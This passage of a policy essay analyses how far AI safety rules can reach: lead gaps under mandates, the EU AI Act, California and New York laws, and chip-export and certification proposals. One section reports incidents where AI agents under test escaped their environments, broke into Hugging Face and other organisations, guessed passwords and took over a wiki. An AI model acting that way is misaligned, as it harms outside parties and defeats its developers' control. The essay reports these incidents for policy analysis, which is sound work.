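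The gap also varies by task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, with plans to publish its weights. In preliminary tests of skill at cyberattacks, the model performed "significantly below" the latest frontier models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

A mandate's effect on this gap depends on whether it delays releases or slows development. Suppose that the leader is g months ahead, that both sides normally advance at the same pace, and that a rule cuts the leader's pace to a fraction s of what it was. If the followers carry on as before, then after t months

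gap = g − (1 − s) × t

The table applies this to a seven-month lead. The first row covers a different kind of rule, under which the company holds each finished model for testing while working on the next.

| Effect of the rule on the leader | Gap after a year | When the followers catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Every release waits three months, development continues | 4 months | Never |
| Development slows by a quarter | 4 months | After 28 months |
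| Development slows by half | 1 month | After 14 months |
| Development stops | Followers are 5 months ahead | After 7 months |

A fixed testing period therefore shortens the leader's lead once, while a slower pace shortens it further every month. The 18 days that Anthropic lost in June were about 8% of a seven-month lead. If the lead were four months, the smallest on record, a three-month wait would cut it to one month, and halving the leader's pace would eliminate it in eight months. These figures are for released models. If developers could keep using new models internally while they waited for tests, the delay would slow their research less.

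If the leaders slowed down, the followers might slow down too. Some of the followers' speed comes from adopting the leaders' published methods and from training on the answers of the leaders' models, a practice called distillation. Followers would have less to copy, and one that had nearly caught up would have to make its own advances, which is normally slower and more expensive.

Chinese developers also have much less compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total at the end of 2025. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

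Chinese companies have stayed within 14 months of the frontier despite these shortages, and their government might concentrate its chips in one or two companies if it saw a chance to take the lead. If the United States slowed down for a long time, it would therefore probably lose the lead eventually, though later than the table suggests. It probably would not lose the lead by testing for a few months before each release, unless the gap was already near its minimum.

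## What rules on the sale of AI can and cannot reach

A company that offers an AI model in the European Union must follow the EU's AI Act wherever it trained the model. Because of rules like this, the sceptics are mostly wrong that AI products made abroad without a mandate can still reach the country that imposed one. They have a better case about AI that isn't for sale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. A research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the attack, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to it.

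### How the AI Act reaches foreign developers

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and is applying it in stages. Some of its rules concern general-purpose models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of tasks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the rules bind any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established.

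A company can place a model on the market without charging for it. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists examples from the European Commission's guidelines, including offering a model through a website, app or cloud service and uploading it to a public repository. Some internal uses also count, if they are essential to a service the company provides to others or affect the rights of people in the EU. The Act also requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative in the Union, whose obligations go well beyond receiving correspondence, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

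Some of the Act's duties concern the model itself, while others concern only how people use AI in Europe.

| Duty | What it covers | Can a company confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents | The most capable general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Only partly, since the same model usually serves every market |
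| Document the model, summarise its training data, have a copyright policy | General-purpose models, with exceptions for some open-source ones | Mostly, since documents can differ by market |
| Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | Systems for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring | Often |
| Tell people they are talking to a machine, label deepfakes | Chatbots and content generators | Easily |
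| Avoid banned practices such as social scoring | Particular uses of AI | Easily |

The duties in the first row matter most for catastrophic risks. Suppose a test shows that a model can help someone make a weapon. If the developer retrains the model to remove the ability, users everywhere get the safer version. But if the developer adds a filter that blocks dangerous requests, it could in principle turn the filter on only for European users.

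The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, run its own evaluations and require a company to reduce a risk. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales. The office began by sending formal requests for information to more than 30 providers.

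### Forecasts of a Brussels effect for AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (August 2022), Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that parts of the Act, then still a proposal, would spread beyond Europe. Using an extended version of Bradford's conditions, they argued that the EU market was large, that multinational companies served much of it, and that the EU had the expertise to write workable rules. They also expected that for some products a company would have to develop a separate European version from an early stage and maintain both versions, which would be expensive.

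Siegmann and Anderljung forecast a partial effect. They thought companies were likely to apply the EU's standards worldwide to medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less likely to do so for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They estimated that the proposed high-risk rules would cover only 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market. They also expected other countries to copy parts of the Act, especially those that traded heavily with the EU, and thought China was more likely to do so than the United States.

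Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, was more doubtful. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) summarises his view that the Act would affect companies and governments abroad, but that companies would differ greatly in their ability to get round its requirements, keep their European operations separate or lobby for lenient enforcement.

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expected the EU AI Act to spread but doubted that this would be good. The Act borrows its method from product safety law, which treats a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. This method suits faulty machines better than violations of rights or many small harms that add up. Countries that copied the Act would copy this weakness, and the EU might then find it harder to agree on stronger protections by treaty.

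There is also disagreement about how expensive it is to keep two standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument that AI rules are easier to confine to Europe than privacy rules, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full paperwork. It also cites a reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, apply to the model itself, so making a different model for each market would be expensive for a company that follows the code.

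### What companies and governments did

The Commission published the code in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed it, among others. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The Act still binds companies that did not sign, and they have to show compliance another way.

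Some companies have acted worldwide as the code recommends. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organisations, and according to Mondaq, a legal news site, the code suggests staged access, vetted users and monitoring for misuse. But Anthropic and OpenAI both published their own safety policies in 2023, two years before the code, so the code may largely describe what the more careful developers already did. Nobody seems to have done a before-and-after comparison for AI models of the kind Frankenreiter did for websites.

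Apple and Meta have also delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. These cases are weak evidence about the AI Act, though, because Apple blamed an EU competition law and Meta's main difficulty was with data protection. Apple's AI features and Meta's assistant reached the EU in 2025.

Meanwhile the EU has postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites late technical standards and a greater compliance burden than expected. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Crum also describes pressure from the Trump administration, which objected on behalf of American companies to European digital rules and penalties. In 2025, this pressure and complaints from European companies and politicians led the Commission to consider pausing the Act.

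The Act has influenced the form of other countries' laws more than their content. South Korea and Vietnam have passed laws that, like the Act, treat AI as a product to make safe, and Brazil and Canada have proposed such laws, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026). But Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Most of the binding duties fell on businesses that use or supply AI products, because existing regulators already supervised those businesses.

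On this evidence, the 2022 forecast was roughly right that the effect would be partial. Its prediction about high-risk products is the weakest so far, because companies have little reason to follow the rules for those products worldwide before the rules take effect in Europe.

### Complying, evading or leaving

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game with three steps. A government decides whether to regulate, companies decide whether to comply or evade, and the government then either accepts the evasion or extends its enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. A company that still finds the rules too burdensome can leave the market, as Google left China when it would no longer censor its search results.

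A company's choice at the second step depends on what it expects at the third. Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of €20 billion a year and makes €1 billion of annual profit in Europe. The largest possible fine is €600 million. If the developer thinks it has a one-in-four chance of paying that fine, the expected cost of evasion is €150 million. It would then comply with a rule that cost €100 million a year but evade one that cost €300 million. If it thought the Commission would combine the fine with a one-year ban from the European market, the expected cost of evasion would rise to €400 million, and it would comply with both rules.

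US pressure can therefore weaken the Act even if its text stays the same. If fining an American company might lead to tariffs on European exports, the Commission is more likely to accept evasion, and companies that expect this have less reason to comply. Postponing rules may have a similar effect by suggesting that the EU will give way again.

The same game has an international version, in which governments also compete for investment. A government that regulates alone risks regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit the difference between its rules and those of laxer countries. If each government closes its market to avoid this, companies have to build separate products and lose the savings of selling one model everywhere. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) predicts that this dilemma may lead countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules. In the summary of their work,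 Lancieri and colleagues thought a Brussels effect unlikely in the near future and expected governments to insist on their own rules for sensitive matters such as computing infrastructure and training data.

### Break-ins by models under test

The game assumes that a company has something to sell in the regulated market. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had carried out an attack on it from start to finish. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents, which had been taking part in an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, drew attention to the internal model's broad role, which OpenAI had disclosed in a technical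 report.

Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test, after guessing passwords it treated as part of the exercise. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs.

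These incidents support premise 3 because a model can harm people in a country where nobody has offered it for sale. The known damage was limited, but a more capable model might do much more. Developers can also use a model for a long time before release. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Companies may never release some of their models, including those they use to develop better ones. The EU's code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of serious risk, but a developer gains most from that ability by using it in-house.

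### The dispute over the research exemption

The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from an environment that was meant to be closed. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked a real company even though OpenAI did not intend a real-world test.

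The Commission argues that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. On this reading, if the developer later sells the model in Europe, the duties also cover the period before the sale. But they may never have applied to a model that the developer never sells, and a company testing a model may not yet have decided whether to release it.

Pistillo describes how the Act could cover many internal models. If a company builds a model into a system and starts using the system for its own work, the Act's introductory text suggests that the model counts as being on the market. The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but Pistillo thinks research aimed at making products does not qualify. He compares this exemption with one in the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled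 conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By that analogy, an experiment that spread to other companies' computers would be hard to describe as controlled.

The same introductory text complicates this reading, because it says the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also defines putting a system into service partly as supplying it for a company's "own use in the Union", so a developer whose staff use a model only in California could argue that the definition does not cover it. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if people in Europe used the system's output, but no court has decided the question.

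The rules on reporting have similar gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, which it did, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. OpenAI has since filed a report about agents that took over a German wiki. Nothing was stolen in that case, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, it is unclear what deadline applies to unintended behaviour with no measurable harm.

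The Commission has acted despite the legal doubts. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models could break out of the environments they ran in. In December, people familiar with the matter said the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

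Even if the Act doesn't cover the unreleased models, the Commission has some influence over the companies, because both sell other models in Europe and both signed the code. By signing, they promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. A developer with no European business would have little reason to answer the Commission's letters.

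Lawmakers are discussing whether to amend the exemption. The EU could, for example, make a company's access to the market depend on how it tests all its models, including those it keeps for itself. Inspectors would then have to judge conduct inside a foreign laboratory, which is harder than examining a product on sale.

### Open-weight models

The Act treats uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, so it covers foreign companies that release their models for free this way. It relaxes some of the paperwork for open-source models, but not for those capable enough to pose the most serious risks. On paper, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model has much the same safety duties as OpenAI.

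These duties are much harder to enforce. Closing the EU market would not hurt a developer that earns no money in Europe, and the Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets there. The Commission could press a website to remove the files, but people could keep using the copies they already had and strip out the safeguards.

A developer can try to keep its model out of Europe. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models bars individuals and companies based in the EU from using the versions that process images as well as text, but a licence does not stop anyone from downloading a file. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans takes on the developer's duties. This rule covers a business that sells software in Europe but has no effect on a criminal who runs the model on a private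 computer.

Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. A dangerous ability that the Act keeps out of commercial products might therefore become available for download fairly soon, unless open-weight developers also remove it or withhold the model. The sale rule may mostly delay this kind of risk, but the delay could still be useful if governments and companies use it to repair the weaknesses that such models would exploit.

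### California and New York

California can regulate some of what the EU cannot, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its requirements apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on new models at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The penalty for a violation can be up to $1 million.

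SB 53 expressly covers internal deployment. Pistillo contrasts it with the AI Act, which is unclear about whether it covers internal models. Under SB 53, the largest developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own frontier models, and regularly send the state a summary of these assessments. But the law mostly requires companies to make plans, follow them and disclose what happens. It doesn't set a safety level that models must reach, so it tests the California effect with a rule that is fairly cheap to comply with.

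New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025, before California adopted SB 53. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that brought it close to California's law, including the same revenue threshold. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an office to oversee developers. The changes are some evidence of a California effect on other states' laws, though two states are too few to show how far it will spread.

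Companies have behaved partly as Vogel would predict. Anthropic, which already published a safety framework, endorsed SB 53 before the governor signed it. OpenAI asked California to treat developers that had signed the EU's code as complying with state rules. That would save those developers work, but it could also let them avoid stricter state rules.

A developer that moved to Texas would probably still be subject to both laws if it kept offering its models in California and New York. SB 53 covers companies based on their training runs and revenue, and doesn't require them to have a Californian headquarters. New York's law applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. A developer that withdrew from both states would give up many of the country's richest customers.

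The duties on internal deployment might be easier to escape. A company that trained and used a model entirely in Texas could argue that California had no right to regulate it. The Supreme Court's decision to uphold California's pork rules makes it harder to challenge a state law just because it affects business elsewhere, but those rules covered meat sold in California. California would find it harder to defend applying its law to a model that never leaves a company in Texas, and the courts have not yet considered such a case under SB 53.

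Unlike California's car standards, neither law depends on a federal waiver, but Congress could override both. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal the laws, and Congress has not overridden them.

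If Congress adopted rules like California's nationwide, as it did with car emissions in 1990, it would remove any remaining advantage of moving to Texas. If it instead blocked state rules without replacing them, developers would no longer have to tell California about the risks of their internal models, and the EU would have to rely on a law that may not cover those models.

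## Proposed trade measures for AI safety

A sale rule puts little pressure on a developer that sells nothing in the regulated market. Under some proposals, regulating countries would press such developers by refusing AI products from countries that do not regulate AI, or by refusing to sell those countries chips. No government has adopted any of these proposals. The United States does restrict chip exports to China, and this probably slows Chinese developers, but China could not get the restrictions lifted by making its AI safer.

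### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would need laws that met agreed safety standards and a regulator able to enforce them. The country might, for example, have to license any model trained with more than 10^24 operations and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, so the organisation would learn fewer trade secrets. A country without the expertise to monitor its companies could ask the organisation to do it.

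Members would ban imports of goods made partly with AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell chips to that country. The organisation would decide which countries qualified for certification. Each member would enforce the bans under its own laws, and the bans would end when the country was certified.

Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Governments normally have to agree before they punish anyone, and each is tempted to leave the job to others. This rule would make punishment the default unless they agreed to waive it. But if one large market left, other members might follow.

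*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a narrower ban, which would apply only to AI from uncertified countries. The paper lists it among several ways to persuade countries to join a safety regime, alongside rewards such as access to compute or advanced models.

Both proposals borrow from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets safety standards and audits how well each country oversees its airlines. It cannot ground a plane, but some countries refuse flights from countries that fall short of its standards. The American aviation regulator assesses foreign governments itself and can stop their airlines from operating in the United States.

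An airline cannot serve New York without landing there, so the United States can keep out the planes it considers dangerous. A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would work less directly. A spreadsheet program written with the help of an uncertified model may be safe, and blocking its import would not stop anyone from using the same model to attack the importing country's computers. Like the American shrimp ban, the measure could succeed only by changing what people do abroad.

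Customs officers would also be unable to tell, by looking at a car, which AI model its designers used. The same kind of problem led the Montreal Protocol's members to drop their ban on goods made with CFCs. Trager and colleagues point to emerging standards for tracking who has handled a digital file, but a carmaker would need such records from every supplier. Since AI now writes much of the world's new software, few products would be free of it. The narrower ban that Ho and colleagues describe would be far easier to enforce, because officials would have to identify only the model itself.

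Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to civilian AI because they expect agreements on military AI to take longer. A country could therefore keep its certificate while its army trained a model that no civilian regulator had examined.

### Withholding chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an input rule called the Secure Chips Agreement. It copies the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to countries that do not comply with international safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that an International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safety rules. Members could reassess a country that later complied.

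Very few companies could supply a country that the members had cut off. Many steps in making advanced chips each depend on one to three companies, nearly all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Each kind of export-controlled nuclear equipment has six to 59 manufacturers. The agreement would also not affect most of the electronics trade, since Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips. Stockpiling would be of limited use, because a developer that stopped buying new chips would soon be unable to compete with those that had them.

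Belfield would build the system in stages. Members would first give each chip a unique number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Auditors would then check a random sample of chips. Later chips could prove their location by answering a coded message. Signals in optical fibre take about 10 milliseconds to cover an extra 1,000 kilometres and back, so a chip smuggled that far from its registered location could not reply in time. Members would wait until the last stage to withhold chips from countries that had stayed out.

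Countries without advanced chips might see these measures as unfairly dividing the world into those allowed a powerful technology and those denied it. Some make the same complaint about the nuclear treaty. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in particular to resent the measures.

### Bills in Congress

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress had passed safeguards. On its own, this limit on domestic production would leave room for leakage, since chips meant for Texas could go to Abu Dhabi instead. The bill would therefore also ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium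 Act* (2026), this would stop a global race to build an AI that destroys the planet.

The ban in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage that buyers wanted for an AI data centre or for training or running AI models at scale. It would also cover resale within a country that did not qualify.

To qualify, a country would need comparable laws ensuring that the government approved AI products before release, which even the EU does not require for general-purpose models. Those laws would also have to ensure that AI did not displace workers, that companies shared the wealth it created, that communities could reject data centres and that data centres provided union jobs. The ban would start on the day the bill became law, before the United States itself had these safeguards.

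The Secretary of Commerce would enforce the ban, but the bill provides no procedure for deciding which foreign laws are comparable, no transition period and no right to a hearing. Few countries could qualify soon, so the bill would do more to freeze new AI capacity worldwide than to draw other governments into a common standard. The bill has made little progress. The House version, introduced in June 2026, went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

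In September Sanders introduced another bill with Representative Greg Casar. It would outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks or could overpower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Its international provisions are much less specific than the March bill's export ban. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the United States would pursue "international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls". The summary does not specify which goods the United States would withhold, from which countries, or what those countries would have to do to regain access.

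The new department would work with the State Department on an agreement to ban superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But American developers would have to stop before anyone else had promised to. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause for that reason. A treaty that took effect only once a minimum number of countries had joined would avoid this problem, but it would also delay the pause.

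### Comparison with the Montreal Protocol

The table compares the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions with the two main kinds of AI proposal.

| | CFCs under Article 4 | AI products under certification | AI chips under an export ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted item | The chemicals and some goods containing them | Models, or any goods made with their help | Advanced chips, or all hardware for AI |
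| Substitutes | Other chemicals and processes, some of them cheaper | AI from certified countries | Older chips, home-made chips, more efficient training |
| Producers | Few companies, but China and India could make their own | A handful of frontier developers, many smaller ones | One to three companies at many steps |
| Detection | Laboratory tests, and later air monitoring | Possible for models, very hard for goods | Easy for large data centres, hard for single chips |
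| Rewards for joining | Trade, money and extra time | Trade and help with regulation | Chips |
| Goods made with the item | Members considered a ban and dropped it | Banned in the broader version | Not covered |

Progress on substitutes made the Montreal Protocol easier to keep, but it would gradually undo an AI agreement based on chips. Texas Instruments stopped damaging the ozone layer when it found a way to make electronics without CFCs, whereas a developer cut off from Nvidia's chips can use Huawei's to build the same dangerous model.

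The rewards differ in a similar way. The Multilateral Fund paid factories to install CFC-free equipment, which did not help them make more CFCs. Chips offered as a reward for joining an AI agreement could be used for the activity that the agreement would limit. A country could join, receive the chips and later leave with much more compute than it had before.

One clear advantage of chips over CFCs as a point of control is that no country can yet make the most advanced AI chips without foreign suppliers, whereas India and China did not need foreign CFCs.

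### How trade law would apply

Chips are goods, so they fall under the GATT, which restricts bans on exports as well as imports. Offering a model over the internet is closer to providing a service, so the relevant treaty would be the General Agreement on Trade in Services. Trager and colleagues note that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all, since countries have made no specific commitments about it, but they think earlier WTO rulings on new technologies suggest that it does.

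The services agreement has exceptions much like those the United States relied on in the shrimp dispute, including one for measures necessary to protect life or health. To decide whether a measure is necessary, a WTO panel considers how important the measure's aim is, how much the measure contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. The panel also asks whether the government had a reasonable alternative that would restrict trade less.

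Trager and colleagues expect AI controls to qualify for this exception if they follow international standards and reduce the risk in practice. A ban on models from uncertified countries would have a better chance than a ban on everything those models had helped to make, because the broader ban would restrict far more trade for little extra safety. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would be hard to defend under the exception, because it could deny a country access to chips over union jobs or electricity prices.

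Both treaties also have a security exception that allows a country to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in circumstances that include war or another emergency in international relations. The wording gives governments a lot of freedom, but in a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled that it could review whether such an emergency existed.

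This exception fits controls on a military rival better than it fits certification, which would also penalise friendly countries that were merely slow to pass a law. A government that relies on the exception has less legal reason to offer its target a fair way to comply. After the shrimp rulings, the United States had to accept other countries' methods and explain its refusals. It has faced no similar pressure to tell China what would end the chip controls.

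### American chip controls and their effects

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It also restricts exports of the machines used to make these chips, with help from allies such as the Netherlands and Japan. The Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would write into law President Trump's prohibition on selling the most capable chips to foreign adversaries.

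For other advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the buyer would not support an adversary's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations, and that the sale would not harm America's technological lead. A Chinese company might be able to satisfy the department about military use. But safety testing would not help it meet the condition about America's lead, which would be harder to meet if a Chinese model were both safer and more capable.

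For years Chinese developers legally got around the rules by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented chips abroad entirely, according to unnamed sources in the *Business Times* article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

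If that is right, chip controls could make a safety mandate in the United States much easier to sustain. If a mandate slowed American developers by a quarter while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the American lead would shrink by three months a year. If a chip shortage also halved the Chinese pace, the lead would instead grow by three months a year. But the estimate comes from only one company, and release dates measure progress only roughly, since a developer may improve its models more when it waits longer between releases.

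Smuggling weakens the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months before American authorities broke it up. At $30,000 a chip, that is a little over 5,000 chips. In 2024 Belfield cited assessments that diversion was small and insignificant, but Epoch AI's later estimate of chips smuggled into China suggests that it no longer was. Even so, China's share of the world's AI compute remains small.

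Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smugglers, foreign providers and private computers, where regulators see less of their activity. Gomes also argues that restrictions alone cannot keep other countries from building capable AI, citing R1, a strong open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 despite the controls. R1 is good evidence that controls do not stop a rival, but weaker evidence that they fail to slow one, since a later DeepSeek model still trailed the best American models.

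Chip controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and to train models with less compute. It is hard to say how much the controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking, because China was already trying to build its own industry before 2022. Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. But as the controls continue, Chinese factories are likely to rely more on equipment that the United States and its allies do not control, which would make an offer to lift the controls less valuable.

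### Checking how a country uses its chips

A chip agreement between rivals would need inspectors who could tell how each side was using its chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls rely on officials being able to verify how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect chips that pass through third countries and stop restricted companies from renting chips. The controls do not give officials any of these abilities.

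Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware by how close they were to working. Some are available now. Electricity use and heat can reveal a large data centre, and cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested this software against an operator who tries to disguise the training.

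The methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. One is a meter inside the chip that counts its calculations, so that inspectors could check whether anyone had trained a model above an agreed limit. Today's chips contain counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and the chip's owner can tamper with them. Ansari cites research estimating that reliable meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in April 2026, they would come into general use between late 2031 and 2034. More countries may be able to make advanced chips by then, and they would have no obligation to install the meters.

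Ansari argues that the meters have to reveal tampering but do not have to be impossible to break. Nuclear inspectors rely on methods that reveal tampering, and an AI treaty could do the same. If a government broke the meter on its chips, the other side would at least know that something was wrong.

### Two powers

Between two countries, a trade threat can work only if each would lose more from a breakdown in their trade (L) than it expects to gain by racing ahead instead of accepting limits on AI (G). Even then each needs some confidence in the other, because a country that joins alone loses the trade too. If p is the probability that the other will join, joining pays when

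p > 1/2 + G ÷ (2 × L)

Suppose that a breakdown in trade would cost a country $400 billion. If the country expected to gain $100 billion by racing, it should join only if it was more than 62.5% sure that the other country would. If it expected to gain $300 billion, it would have to be more than 87.5% sure. If it expected to gain more than $400 billion, it should not join even if it was certain that the other country would.

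The size of G depends mostly on what leaders believe about AI. According to Roll Call, President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China by a lot. For someone who takes the first claim literally, no loss of trade could outweigh winning. Trump also repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

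A leader who thinks the race would probably end in disaster for everyone has much less to gain from it. If the other side has truly stopped, G may even be negative, and then the country needs no trade threat to stop too, only good evidence that its rival has stopped. Some AI executives talk as if they hold this view. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Their companies have not had to give up anything for these promises so far because nobody has met the condition, and governments rather than executives would have to make the agreement.

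After President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

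None of these reported commitments includes inspections or makes trade depend on safety. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked in September for an agreement on both inspections and safety standards. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by mostly Chinese institutions and companies including Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, also calls for countries to coordinate verification so that they can check and compare safety commitments. The report does not represent the Chinese government's position.

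The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so threatening to withhold them would add little pressure. It could instead offer to sell them in return for verified safety measures. Belfield argues that the Secure Chips Agreement would give China this option, which current controls do not. But the sales would strengthen the United States' main rival before there were reliable meters to check what the chips were doing. The sponsors of the AI OVERWATCH Act want to protect the American lead for its own sake, so they would be unlikely to trade it for safety measures.

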